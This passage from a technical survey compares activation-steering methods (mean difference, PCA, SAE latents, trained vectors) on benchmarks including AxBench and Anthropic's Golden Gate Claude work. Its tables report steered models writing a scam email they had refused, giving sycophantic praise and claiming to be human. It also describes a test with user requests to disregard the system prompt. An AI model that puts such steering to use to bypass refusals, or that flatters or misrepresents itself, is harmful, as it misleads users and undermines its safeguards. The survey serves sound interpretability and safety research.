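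For paired PCA, the effects ranged from −0.46 to 0.14. This is weak evidence against the paired PCA direction, because the vector had length one and Im and Li did not tune the strength in this test.

For refusal, the difference between the two scores may also hide a large effect. Answers scored 10 with the mean-difference vector added and 9.6 with it subtracted, a difference of only 0.4 points. With PCA, they scored about 4.5 in either direction. If the PCA scores are close to those of the unsteered model, the mean-difference vector made answers look like refusals whichever way it was applied. The classifier vector scored 10 both ways. Perhaps the steered text had become incoherent and GPT-4 counted it as a failure to answer, since its instructions covered refusal but not fluency.

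### Results with vectors of equal length

Siu and colleagues removed the difference in length by scaling every vector to length one in their *SteeringSafety* benchmark, first released as *SteeringControl*. Their targets include compliance with harmful requests, hallucination and bias.

Three of Siu and colleagues' five methods add a vector: PCA, LAT and a mean difference from multiple-choice questions. For each, they searched over layers and whole-number strengths from −3 to 3, rejecting any setting that changed the model's next-token probabilities too much on ordinary instructions.

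They define the effect on a target as the share of the possible improvement that steering achieves:

(steered score − unsteered score) / (1 − unsteered score)

The table gives the ratio of this effect to the side effects. A negative ratio means that steering moved the target behaviour in the wrong direction. The figures come from the 2026 version of the benchmark, which slightly revised the earlier figures.

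| Target and model | Mean difference | PCA | LAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, Gemma 2 2B | 0.00 | −0.25 | −0.73 |
| Refusal, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.90 | 0.54 | −0.29 |
| Refusal, Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| Hallucination, Gemma 2 2B | 0.04 | −0.79 | −0.31 |
| Hallucination, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.79 | 1.76 | 0.20 |
| Hallucination, Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.24 | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Bias, Gemma 2 2B | −0.41 | 1.77 | 7.05 |
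| Bias, Llama 3.1 8B | 4.26 | 2.13 | 1.42 |
| Bias, Qwen 2.5 7B | −0.05 | 5.31 | 8.37 |

The mean difference has the best ratio in four of the nine rows, LAT in four and PCA in one. These results don't show the large advantage that Im and Li found for the mean difference. The high ratios for bias mostly reflect small side effects, since every method achieved less than 20% of the possible improvement. On refusal, all three methods did far worse than removing a mean-difference direction, and this was not limited to Llama.

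The limit on steering strength may have reduced the effect of all three methods, because the search often selected the maximum, 3. Besides using different vectors, the methods apply them in different places. The mean-difference method steers only the tokens after the instruction, PCA steers every token at one layer, and LAT adds vectors at several layers.

PCA and LAT have more in common than their different results suggest. Siu and colleagues ran PCA on all activations pooled together, while LAT uses differences between randomly paired activations. If W is the covariance within each class and the classes are equally large, the pooled activations have covariance

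W + μμᵀ/4

Subtracting one randomly chosen activation from another doubles this covariance and leaves its principal directions unchanged. The two methods would therefore find nearly the same direction if they used the same activations and LAT did not rescale each difference to length one. In the benchmark they use different activations because LAT has its own prompt template. The gap between them on bias in Gemma, 7.05 against 1.77, must come from the template, the rescaling or the extra layers.

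Neither method benefits from matched pairs, so W includes everything that varies between prompts, such as topic and length. The results therefore don't establish how well PCA works on matched pairs with alternating signs.

A separate experiment gives some support to PCA's best result on hallucination, which was with Llama 3.1 8B. Xu and colleagues steered the same model on TruthfulQA with vectors computed from last-token activations on pairs of truthful and false answers. Multiple-choice accuracy rose from 50.6% without steering to 56.8% with the mean difference and 62.7% with PCA. They do not say which of EasySteer's two PCA versions they used. When the model wrote its own answers, the two methods were nearly equal, with 45.9% for the mean difference and 45.3% for PCA. On the smaller Qwen2.5 1.5B, the mean difference was slightly ahead in both formats, by 0.9 points on multiple choice and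 1.6 on written answers.

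## The Golden Gate Bridge latent: steering with one dictionary direction

The directions tested so far all came from examples of a concept that researchers had named in advance. Latents became widely known as an alternative in May 2024, when Anthropic amplified one latent in Claude 3 Sonnet and the model began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Five months later, Anthropic tested latents more systematically, on social bias, with mixed results.

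### How the researchers found the latent

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, where they expected to find abstract concepts. The SAEs had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token, and the reconstructions captured at least 65% of the variance in the activations. About 65% of the latents in the largest SAE were dead (never active in a sample of 10 million tokens), which left roughly 12 million.

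Twelve million latents are too many to inspect by hand, so the researchers searched with prompts. They ran a short text about a concept through the model, listed the latents most active on a particular token, and read their automatically generated labels. On the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the most active latent in the largest SAE was the Golden Gate Bridge latent. The next four responded to the word "bridge" in several languages, to phrases containing "Golden Gate", to the names of specific bridges, and to landmarks such as Machu Picchu.

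The most active latents often related to punctuation or grammar. In those cases, the researchers used several prompts and kept only the latents that were active on all of them and inactive on prompts without the concept. The method also worked with images, although the SAEs were trained only on text. After the researchers excluded latents that were active on a photo of Taylor Swift, the same bridge latent ranked first for a photo of the Golden Gate Bridge.

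Anthropic's researchers checked the label by having Claude 3 Opus rate how well it fit about 1,000 passages that activated the latent. The strongest activations were essentially all on references to the bridge, while weaker ones included other San Francisco landmarks and similar bridges. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* notes that most of the latent's activations are weak, and that Opus rated the median one as irrelevant to the bridge. It estimates that the label fits fewer than 10% of the activations. This is a more serious problem for detecting references to the bridge than for steering, because steering sets the latent to a very high value.

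### What happened at ten times the maximum

Templeton and colleagues measure clamp strength in multiples of the highest activation they saw for that latent in the SAE's training data. They clamped the bridge latent to ten times this maximum. When asked about its physical form, Claude normally answers that it is an AI model and has none. Anthropic reports that the steered model answered, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge… my physical form is the iconic bridge itself…". The latent would normally have been inactive because the question has nothing to do with bridges, so the result is direct evidence about the decoder direction.

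Two days after the paper came out, Anthropic put a steered version of the model online for 24 hours under the name Golden Gate Claude. When asked how to spend $10, it recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. When asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day. Willison (2024) posted a recipe from the model that ended with pouring warm chocolate over the bridge.

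Other latents changed more than the topic:

| Latent | Clamp (× maximum) | Effect on the output |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in code | 3 | An invented error message for correct code |
| Errors in code | −5 | The result that faulty code would have given without its bug |
| Addition | 5 | The answer 3 for a function that multiplies 1 by 2 |
| Sycophantic praise | 5 | Lavish praise for a user who claimed to have invented "Stop and smell the roses" |
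| Scam emails | 10 | A scam email, where the unsteered model refused |
| AI assistant | −2 | A claim to be a person |

The effects on code involve more than vocabulary. With the addition latent clamped, the model also explained that the function returned the sum of its inputs. But each row describes a hand-picked example, and the paper doesn't report how often clamping a latent failed to produce the expected effect.

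### The clamping algorithm

Templeton and colleagues apply the same procedure at every token, including those in the user's question:

1. Encode the activation x to get the activation of every latent, fᵢ(x).
2. Decode these to get the reconstruction, and keep the error, which is x minus the reconstruction.
3. Overwrite the activation of one latent with the chosen value c.
4. Decode again with the new value.
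5. Add the error back and pass the result to the next layer.

The fourth step alone would give the model a reconstruction that lacks up to 35% of the variance, and this loss could change the output whatever the value of c. Adding the error back restores everything the SAE failed to capture. The contributions of the other latents stay the same too, so the whole procedure reduces to

x′ = x + (c − fᵢ(x)) · dᵢ

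This is ordinary steering along the decoder direction dᵢ, except that the strength, c − fᵢ(x), depends on how active the latent already was.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose the bridge latent has the unit-length direction d = (0.6, 0.8) and a maximum activation of 2. One token has the activation x = (4, 1). On this token, the bridge latent has an activation of 1, so it contributes (0.6, 0.8), and the other latents contribute (3, 0). The reconstruction is their sum, (3.6, 0.8), which leaves an error of (0.4, 0.2).

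Clamping the bridge latent to ten times its maximum sets it to 20. Its contribution becomes (12, 16), the new reconstruction is (15, 16), and adding the error gives (15.4, 16.2). The activation has moved by (11.4, 15.2), which is 19d, so clamping the latent to 20 differs here from adding 20d.

The next table shows how far each operation moves a token along d, depending on the latent's activation beforehand.

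| Activation before | Add 20d | Clamp to 20 | Add 2d | Clamp to 2 | Clamp to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 20 | 19 | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| 2 | 20 | 18 | 2 | 0 | −2 |

Once the model has started writing about the bridge, the latent becomes active on the model's own words. Adding a fixed vector pushes the latent's activation on those tokens above the chosen value, whereas clamping holds it at that value on every token. At ten times the maximum, the two methods differ by at most 10%, so a fixed vector of the same strength would probably have produced much the same Golden Gate Claude. The choice matters more for weak steering, because clamping adjusts to the latent's current activation and a fixed vector cannot. Clamping to the maximum leaves a token unchanged if the latent is already there, and clamping to zero removes the latent's contribution wherever it is active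 and does nothing elsewhere.

Clamp values in these experiments were typically between −10 and 10 times the maximum. The encoder never outputs a negative number, but clamping to a negative value still works and subtracts the decoder direction. At around 100 times the maximum, the model typically broke down, for example by repeating one token indefinitely.

Interesting effects usually required clamping the latent to values it never reaches in ordinary text. Templeton and colleagues suspect this is because related latents normally become active together, while clamping changes only one of them. A mean-difference vector doesn't have this limitation, since it includes everything that differs between the positive and negative examples, wanted or not.

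### The argument for a dictionary

One of the two reasons Templeton and colleagues give for preferring a dictionary to probes and contrastive vectors is that the dictionary needs to be trained only once. After that, finding the right direction among millions takes only one or a few prompts.

This saving applies only to concepts in the dictionary. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but the researchers found latents for only about 60% of them in the largest SAE. Whether a concept had its own latent depended closely on how often it appeared in the training data. They estimate that a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens would require a dictionary with around a billion working latents. Anthropic says finding a full set of latents with its 2024 methods would take far more computation than training the model did.

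The second reason is that a dictionary can reveal concepts nobody thought to look for. The researchers asked Claude to forget a word, which a transformer cannot do on request, and it responded that it had. One of the latents active just before the answer was for internal conflicts and dilemmas. When the researchers clamped this latent to twice its maximum, Claude's response included the word and an explanation that it could not actually forget information.

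The researchers say they might not have predicted that this latent would be active, so the search did find an unexpected way to steer the model. But it wasn't needed here, because clamping a latent for openness and honesty also produced an accurate answer. Honesty is an obvious concept to try on a model that is saying something false.

Templeton and colleagues add that with dictionary learning, researchers would not have had to assume that the Othello model represents pieces as black and white. But avoiding that assumption doesn't guarantee finding the right concept. Their paper cites a report that, according to its title, used SAEs on an Othello model and found only 9 of 180 board-state features.

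*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* raises the same doubt about Claude. Of 22 safety-related latents the paper lists from the smallest SAE, only 7 have a counterpart among those it lists from the largest. The lists may well be incomplete, so the true overlap could be higher.

### Latents against vectors from one or two examples

Templeton and colleagues ran a small comparison with contrastive steering, using seven cases where a latent had steered the model successfully and one or two positive and negative examples had been enough to find it. For each case, they computed a mean-difference vector from the same examples, using the middle-layer activation at the last token. They then added the vector at various strengths, which they tuned by hand until the text changed without becoming nonsensical.

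The vector worked about as well as the latent in two cases, gender bias and agreement. Only the latent steered the model usefully in the other five: secrecy, sycophancy, errors in code, self-improving AI and making methamphetamine. The researchers could not interpret any of the mean-difference directions from the passages that most strongly activated them.

The comparison favours latents in two ways. It covers only cases where a latent had already worked, so it excludes any where the contrastive vector worked and the latent failed. It also uses far too few examples for the mean difference to average out accidental differences between the texts. Choosing a latent takes fewer examples because the dictionary's directions already exist, whereas every coordinate of a mean difference has to be estimated from the examples.

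Templeton and colleagues show that a latent can be a better choice than a contrastive vector for someone who has only a couple of examples and a dictionary that contains the concept. They acknowledge that contrastive vectors may be as good or better when more examples are available, and they leave a rigorous comparison to later work.

### A trial on social bias

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested steering on benchmarks instead of single prompts. The researchers chose 29 latents from the largest SAE, most of them related to social bias or political views, and ran every test on every latent. They measured bias with BBQ, a set of questions covering nine kinds of social bias, and with multiple-choice questions about abortion and immigration. They measured capability with MMLU and with PubMedQA, a test of biomedical knowledge.

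They varied the steering strength from −20 to 20. Steering had relatively little effect on capability between −5 and 5, a range that was much the same for all 29 latents. Outside this range, accuracy fell sharply. If these strengths are again multiples of the maximum activation, the clamp on the Golden Gate Bridge latent was twice the range's upper limit. That latent was not among the 29, but Golden Gate Claude's preoccupation with the bridge suggests that the model would not have been much use for other work.

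In *Appendix to “Evaluating Feature Steering”*, Durmus and colleagues (2024) illustrate the loss of quality with a latent for awareness of gender bias. They asked the model to complete a sentence about a nurse. Without steering, it offered versions with both "he" and "she". At strength 5, it chose "she" and explained that nursing has historically been female-dominated. At strength 12, it ignored the sentence and talked about men and women in elementary teaching.

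The post does not make entirely clear how the researchers applied the latents. It describes adding a constant in the latent's direction but refers to the original paper, which used clamping, for details. At strength 5, the two methods differ by at most a fifth. At strength 0, adding leaves the model unsteered, while clamping switches the latent off, so the baseline could differ wherever the latent is normally active.

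Within the safe range, some latents did roughly what their labels suggest. Raising the strength of a latent for anti-abortion views from −5 to 5 made the model choose anti-abortion answers 50 percentage points more often. A latent for left-wing ideologies reduced the share of anti-abortion answers by 47 percentage points. Two latents, one for neutrality and one for multiple perspectives, tended to lower the scores for all nine kinds of bias in BBQ. Between strengths 0 and 5, the multiple-perspectives latent reduced age bias by 17% and disability bias by 7%, while accuracy held steady. The neutrality latent slightly reduced accuracy.

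Other results were harder to predict. Amplifying the latent for awareness of gender bias increased gender bias by 10%. The latent's label comes from texts that discuss gender bias, so users can infer the topic from it but not whether amplification will make the output more or less biased. A mean-difference vector has a clearer sign because the researcher decides which examples are positive.

The same latent also increased age bias by 13%, although it doesn't necessarily respond to text about age. On immigration, the anti-abortion latent raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6 points, while the latent chosen for immigration raised it by only 3.9 points. According to the appendix, the immigration latent responds to the idea of foreigners taking jobs from native workers, which is narrower than immigration as a whole. A latent that detects an argument also doesn't necessarily make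 the model's answers support it. Anthropic concludes that the contexts that activate a latent don't reliably predict its effects. Later work tried to address this by choosing latents according to their effect on the output.

Some of these side effects may come from the model rather than the latents, because views on abortion and immigration often go together in the text it learned from. Durmus and colleagues tested this indirectly by giving the unsteered model prompts that ranged from strong support to strong opposition on each issue. Prompts about abortion moved the share of anti-abortion answers between 12.8% and 83.0% (a range of 70 points) and the share of anti-immigration answers between 16.3% and 51.5% (35 points), so the effect on immigration answers was half as large as the effect on abortion answers. The equivalent ratio was 44% for prompts about immigration and 43% for the anti-abortion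 latent (21.6 points against 50). By this rough measure, the latent was about as precise as a written instruction. The experiment did not include contrastive vectors.

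## AxBench: 500 concepts steered by each method

Wu and colleagues built AxBench to make the kind of rigorous comparison between steering methods that Anthropic had left to later work. They tested each method on 500 concepts at four places across two models, with the same instructions and judge. The mean difference steered better than latents, and latents steered better than both methods based on PCA. All of these methods did far worse than a prompt that asks the model to include the concept.

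### Concepts, examples and instructions

The four places are layers 10 and 20 of Gemma 2 2B and layers 20 and 31 of Gemma 2 9B, both instruction-tuned. Gemma Scope has an SAE for each of these layers, and Neuronpedia has automatic labels for the latents. Wu and colleagues sampled 500 labels per layer and treated each label as a concept. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reuses the benchmark and lists three of the concepts for layer 20 of the 9B model: "terms related to online gambling and casinos", a concept about biochemical compounds, and "specific names and geographical locations, particularly related to legal cases or contexts".

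Each concept has 144 example texts. The positive and negative ones are responses to different instructions, so they do not form matched pairs. The negative texts are also largely the same across concepts.

The steering test uses instructions from Alpaca-Eval, a collection of general requests to AI assistants. Few of these relate to concepts such as gambling or biochemistry, so a good answer has to address the request and also include the concept. For each concept, the model answers ten instructions at each of 14 steering strengths, with at most 128 tokens per answer. AxBench uses five of the instructions to choose the best strength and the other five to calculate the score.

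Jørgensen and Hansen describe AxBench as using one steering strength for all concepts. But according to Wu and colleagues, the strength is chosen separately for each concept, so a latent that needs unusually strong steering can get it.

Five answers at each strength is a small sample for choosing the best one. If a weak method has a 10% chance of producing an acceptable answer at any strength, the chance of at least one acceptable answer in five is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, so between five and six of the 14 strengths would look promising by luck. The choice among them is close to random, and the held-out score will tend to fall short of the method's score at its best strength. This probably lowers the scores of weak methods more than strong ones, and it doesn't affect prompting, which has no strength to choose.

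### How the score works

GPT-4o-mini rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 on three scales: whether the concept is present, whether the answer follows the instruction, and whether the text is fluent. Call these ratings c, i and f. The overall score is their harmonic mean:

overall = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

An answer that is full of gambling terms, only loosely addresses the request, and reads well gets ratings of 2, 1 and 2, so its score is 3 / (0.5 + 1 + 0.5) = 1.5.

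If one of the ratings is zero, the formula divides by zero, so the score is defined as the value it approaches as that rating shrinks, which is zero. With the other two ratings at 2, a concept rating of 0.1 would give 3 / (10 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 0.27, and 0.01 would give 0.03.

The harmonic mean makes the test strict because a single rating of 0 makes the whole score 0. An ordinary unsteered answer is fluent and helpful but lacks the concept, so its ratings are 0, 2 and 2. Their ordinary average is 1.33, but their harmonic mean is 0. A model that repeats "casino" for 128 tokens also scores 0.

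Each answer receives three ratings of 0, 1 or 2, which combine into a score of 0, 1, 1.2, 1.5 or 2. The average of 0.165 for latents therefore means that between 8% and 17% of the answers were rated above 0 on all three scales. For the mean difference, which averaged 0.239, the range is 12% to 24%. Most of the steered answers in these averages were therefore rated 0 on at least one scale.

### How each method gets its vector

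Except where noted, the methods below all steer by adding a multiple of one vector at one layer.

- Mean difference: the usual subtraction, with averages over every token of the texts.
- PCA: the first principal component of the positive activations alone.
- LAT: the version that pairs activations at random.
- Probe: the weights of a linear classifier.
- SAE: the decoder direction of the latent whose label supplied the concept.
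- SAE-A: the decoder direction of whichever latent best separates the positive training texts from the negative ones, regardless of its label.
- ReFT-r1: a vector trained by gradient descent to produce the positive texts.

ReFT-r1 (rank-1 representation fine-tuning) is Wu and colleagues' own method, and they designed it to detect and steer with the same vector w. For each token, it computes a detection score, max(0, w · h), where h is the token's activation. During training, it takes the k highest detection scores in a text, averages them, and adds w times this average to the activations:

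h → h + (average of the top k scores) · w

Training then adjusts w to make this loss small:

loss = −log p(positive response | instruction) + λ · (sum of the scores outside the top k)

The first term rewards a vector that makes the model more likely to write the response containing the concept. The second pushes the detection score towards zero on most tokens, so that only a few relevant ones score high. At test time, the researchers add αw, as with any other steering vector. Because ReFT-r1 is trained on the model's output, it takes the later layers into account, whereas the mean difference only describes where the two groups of activations lie.

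Prompting and fine-tuning serve as reference points. For prompting, GPT-4o-mini writes an instruction telling the model to include the concept, and the researchers put it before the request. The fine-tuning methods are LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which trains small matrices added to the model's weights, and LoReFT, which trains a small edit to the activations. Both act at four layers instead of one.

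### Steering and detection results

AxBench also tests whether each method can detect its concept in new texts. Some negative texts are difficult because they use related words in a different sense. The measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. The table combines the steering scores with the average AUROCs, most of which also appear on Stanford NLP's *Concept detection leaderboard*.

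| Method | Average steering score | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | Detection AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT | 0.741 | 0.701 | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.764 | – |
| LoRA | 0.615 | 0.637 | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.580 | – |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 | 0.938 |
| Mean difference | 0.239 | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 | 0.942 |
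| SAE | 0.165 | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 | 0.695 |
| SAE-A | 0.157 | 0.166 | 0.132 | 0.186 | 0.143 | 0.917 |
| LAT | 0.127 | 0.117 | 0.130 | 0.127 | 0.134 | 0.712 |
| PCA | 0.105 | 0.107 | 0.083 | 0.128 | 0.104 | 0.652 |
| Probe | 0.098 | 0.095 | 0.091 | 0.108 | 0.099 | 0.940 |

The mean difference scored 45% higher than latents on average, but most of its lead comes from the earlier layer in each model. It led by 0.120 and 0.131 points at the earlier layers, compared with 0.027 and 0.018 at the later ones. The lead probably shrinks because the mean difference loses much more than latents do when steering starts at a later layer. Each layer has its own list of concepts, but the later lists don't seem to be harder, because prompting, which doesn't depend on a layer, scored about the same on both lists for each model.

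Wu and colleagues also compared each method with the labelled latent concept by concept, counting a tie as half a win. On average, ReFT-r1 won 81.8% of these comparisons and the mean difference won 58.7%. SAE-A won 48.8%, LAT 45.5%, PCA 43.1% and the probe 43.0%. (The text of the paper gives higher figures for two of them, 88.0% for ReFT-r1 and 61.6% for the mean difference, which don't match the averages in its own table.)

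A win rate of 58.7% is a modest lead. Since ties count as half, the share of concepts where the mean difference won was about 17 percentage points higher than the share where it lost. The latent could easily work better for steering towards a particular concept.

Latents beat LAT and PCA at all four layers, although the lead over LAT at layer 31 was only 0.006. PCA, LAT and the probe may have barely changed the model's output. Some labels describe ordinary words or names that an answer may contain even without steering, so a useless vector would still score a little above zero.

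With the larger model, prompting's score rose from about 0.71 to 1.07, while none of the single-vector methods improved much. A larger model is better at following an instruction to mention casinos, but this ability doesn't improve steering with a vector, which bypasses the instruction.

### Detecting a concept without being able to steer it

The probe has the second-highest AUROC in the table but the lowest steering score. Zou and colleagues found the same pattern for utility with logistic regression, and AxBench shows it across 2,000 concepts. The mean difference also separates texts almost perfectly, but steering with it seldom produces an acceptable answer.

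SAE-A gives the same result within a single dictionary. Choosing the latent with labelled examples raised AUROC from 0.695 to 0.917, so the dictionaries usually contained a latent that detected the concept well, but it often wasn't the one with the concept's label. The latents chosen this way steered slightly worse than the labelled ones, scoring 0.157 against 0.165. The examples test only the encoder, while steering uses the decoder. Latents chosen by their effect on the output steer much better.

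The high detection scores are also less impressive given that a bag-of-words classifier, which only counts the words in a text, reached 0.914 on the same test. Most of these concepts can be recognised from vocabulary alone, so AxBench mainly measures steering towards topics and words. Honesty, refusal and the other behaviours in the earlier experiments are harder to recognise this way, so the methods may rank differently on them.

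### Was the comparison fair to PCA?

AxBench didn't test paired PCA, so its PCA results are not evidence against that method. When PCA uses positive texts alone or random pairs, the first component can miss the mean shift, as it probably did with plain differences in the tests on Llama 2.

Wu and colleagues report that PCA and LAT showed no significant difference between using only the positive activations and using both the positive and negative ones, though they give no figures. This is not surprising, because the activations come from individual tokens, and a comma and a verb differ in many ways unrelated to gambling. Including the negative texts adds the difference between the two groups to the variance, but the variation among tokens can easily be larger.

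A fair test would need to pair two answers to the same instruction, one with the concept and one without, and to reverse the sign of every second difference. Wu, Yu and colleagues later created 72 such pairs for each concept because their training method required them. But they copied the mean-difference score from the original paper and did not run PCA, so their results don't show what either method gains from matched pairs.

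### Was it fair to latents?

AxBench's choice of concepts favored latents. All of the concepts came from the labels of the dictionaries being tested, so each one had a latent that was supposed to represent it. A user who starts with their own concept may find that the dictionary has no latent for it, as happened with some London boroughs in Claude 3 Sonnet's dictionary.

The labels were also the latents' main disadvantage, because an inaccurate label lowers the SAE method's score but not its competitors' scores. Suppose Neuronpedia labels a latent "terms related to online gambling", but amplifying it makes the model write about risk in general. GPT-4o-mini writes the positive texts from the label, so the mean difference and ReFT-r1 are fitted to texts about gambling. The judge also scores outputs on gambling, so only the latent gets a zero.

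Wu and colleagues acknowledge that label quality is a problem, and the detection results support this. An AUROC of 0.695 is low for a latent detecting the concept its own label describes, and at layer 20 of the 9B model it was only 0.631. Jørgensen and Hansen later found that latents with labels from human-tagged data steer far better.

Latents may also have been handicapped on the 2B model, because Wu and colleagues steered the instruction-tuned version using dictionaries from the base version. The 9B dictionaries did come from the instruction-tuned model. Latents averaged 0.164 on the 2B model and 0.166 on the 9B model, which suggests the mismatch didn't matter much, but the comparison isn't conclusive because the models differ in other ways too.

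AxBench steered with each latent by adding its decoder direction, whereas Anthropic clamped the latent. An appendix repeats the test with clamping, which did worse on average than addition, so the choice of addition doesn't explain the latents' low scores.

Errors by the judge are harder to rule out. Jørgensen and Hansen show several answers that the judge rated 0 for concept even though their topic was close or identical to the label. They also had a small group of Danish bachelor students rate some answers. The students were generally more generous than the judge, GPT-4o-mini, on some of the scales, but their ratings gave no clear sign that it favoured one steering method over another. If the judge is equally strict with every method, all the scores are lower but the ranking doesn't change.

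### Was it fair to the mean difference?

The mean difference may also have underperformed because its vectors can pick up the difference in style between GPT-4o-mini and Gemma. The negatives are largely the same for every concept, so all 500 vectors for a layer could contain the same unwanted component.

How much the unwanted part matters depends on its direction. If it is as long as the part for the concept and at right angles to it, the vector points 45 degrees away from the concept. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, tested such errors on trained vectors for four traits, such as answering in French or like a pirate, in 18 models. When they rotated the vectors without changing their length, the effect fell by half at about 44 degrees towards a random direction and at about 26 degrees towards the vector for another trait.

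A style of writing is probably more like another trait than like a random direction, so even a small stylistic component could weaken the vector. This would be easy to test by averaging the 500 mean-difference vectors for a layer and subtracting the average from each one before steering. The average should consist mostly of what the vectors have in common.

Averaging over every token is another likely weakness. If a text about a recipe mentions a casino twice, most of its tokens have little to do with gambling, while a difference in style could affect nearly all of them. Panickssery and colleagues avoided this by recording activations only at the answer letter.

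### How far a better vector can go

ReFT-r1 and the mean difference used the same 144 examples and added a single vector at the same layer, but ReFT-r1 averaged more than twice the score. The low scores of the other methods therefore come mostly from how they find the vector, rather than from the limits of steering with a single vector.

Wu, Yu and colleagues took this further with a method called reference-free preference steering (RePS). It trains a vector on two responses to the same instruction, yᶜ with the concept and y without it. While the vector is being added, training tries to increase

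(β / |yᶜ|) · log p(yᶜ) − (1 / |y|) · log p(y)

Here |y| is the number of tokens in a response, which keeps long responses from dominating, and β gives extra weight to responses that the unsteered model finds very unlikely, such as an answer to a programming question that keeps mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge. A second term removes the vector's direction from the activations and rewards the model for preferring the response without the concept. The researchers also vary the steering strength at random during training, which makes the result more stable.

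The same kind of vector, trained only to predict the positive responses, averaged 0.650 over the four layers, compared with 0.720 for RePS. On layer 20 of the 9B model, RePS scored 0.892 and the mean difference scored 0.322. On layer 10 of the 2B model, RePS scored 0.756, higher than prompting at 0.698. The trained vectors take more work than the mean difference, which needs only two averages. The researchers searched through 72 settings for each combination of method and training objective on the Gemma 2 models.

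Gröger and colleagues trained a constant vector for every layer instead of just one layer. On AxBench with Gemma 2 2B, this scored 0.867, close to the 0.914 they obtained with LoRA. Both scores are higher than the original benchmark's prompting scores for the same model. Their LoRA score is also much higher than the one Wu and colleagues reported, so the original fine-tuning scores don't show the limit of what fine-tuning can do.

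The leaderboard now has one vector method ahead of prompting. HyperSteer, a network that produces a steering vector from a written description of the concept, averages 0.917, compared with 0.894 for prompting. But HyperSteer has results for only two of the four layers. Prompting averages 0.903 on those two, so HyperSteer's lead there is only 0.014.

Training also reduces the main advantage of a dictionary, which is that it supplies many directions at once. Wu and colleagues released dictionaries of about 16,000 concepts for both ReFT-r1 and the mean difference, and anyone can browse the ReFT-r1 vectors for the 9B model on Neuronpedia. The examples for such a dictionary cost less than a cent per concept, or under $160 in total. However, training still requires a list of concepts, and Wu and colleagues took theirs from the labels of SAE latents.

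### When prompting fails

Prompting remained well ahead on newer models. Wu, Yu and colleagues tested 100 concepts on Gemma 3 12B and 27B and allowed answers of up to 768 tokens, because they considered the original limit of 128 too restrictive for larger models. Prompting scored 1.486 on the 12B model and 1.547 on the 27B model, while RePS vectors scored 1.230 and 1.269. These scores are not comparable with those for Gemma 2, because the answers were longer and the dataset had been revised.

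In the opposite task, the model must avoid a concept that the request calls for. The scoring is the same except that the concept rating is reversed, so an answer without the concept gets a concept rating of 2. On the 12B model, prompting scored 1.297 and a RePS vector with a negative strength scored 1.035.

The ranking of the methods changed when users tried to override the restriction. The researchers tested this on 20 concepts that a program can check, with requests telling the model to disregard its system prompt. Placing the system prompt before the request scored 0.427 on the 12B model and 0.275 on the 27B model, and placing it after the request lowered the scores to 0.171 and 0.135. The vectors scored 0.870 and 0.734. Larger models follow instructions more closely, including instructions to ignore earlier ones, but a user's request can't undo a change to the model's activations.

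## AxBench repeated with better-chosen latents

AxBench chose latents by their automatic labels, which describe only the text that activates each latent. Several groups have since repeated the benchmark with latents chosen in other ways. Steering scores rose, reaching roughly LoRA's level in two studies. But part of the rise comes from changes to the scoring and the list of concepts, and none of the groups applied those changes to the mean difference.

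### Latents that detect and latents that write

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argue that most latents either detect a pattern in the input or drive the output, and that few do both. They measure each role with a score, and both scores start from a list L of tokens the latent should promote. To get L, they pass the latent's decoder direction straight through the model's output step, a technique called the logit lens, and keep the 20 highest-scoring tokens.

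For the input score, they take between 20 and 100 sentences that strongly activate the latent and note the token in each where its activation peaks. If T is the set of these tokens,

input score = (number of tokens in T that are also in L) / (number of tokens in T)

For the output score, they run the model on a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and raise the latent's activation by ten times the highest activation of any latent. They then find the token from L that ranks highest among the model's predictions. With r for its rank, p for its probability and |V| for the number of tokens in the vocabulary, they compute

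P = (1 − r/|V|) · p

output score = P with the latent amplified − P without

The rank hardly affects the score, because a token with a probability of 0.1 can't rank lower than tenth, and in a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens that makes the factor in brackets at least 0.9999. The second term is close to zero on a neutral prompt. An output score of 0.1 therefore means that, after amplification, one of the latent's 20 tokens has about a 10% chance of coming next.

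One latent in layer 8 of Gemma 2 2B has variants of "primary" at the top of its list. It also responds to that word, so its input score is 0.82, but its output score is 0.000005. Moderate steering had no visible effect on the topic. At high strength, the model kept repeating "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A latent in layer 22 has variants of "hair" on its list, an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. With this latent amplified, the model continued "She saw" by describing a girl in the crowd whose hair was a mess.

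The "primary" latent affects the output, but not in the way its label suggests. In an early layer, a latent that represents the current word leads later layers to predict whatever usually follows that word. Some latents with high scores on both measures behave similarly. One has "contact" at the top of its list, and amplifying it made the model write "lenses".

Arad and colleagues scored 100 random latents from every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Input scores were high in the first half of the model and fell to nearly zero in the last third, where output scores rose. Both scores were low in between. Middle layers can still be useful for steering, since the Golden Gate Bridge latent came from the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet. The output score measures a jump in the probability of a single word, so it may miss latents that change the subject or tone through many different words.

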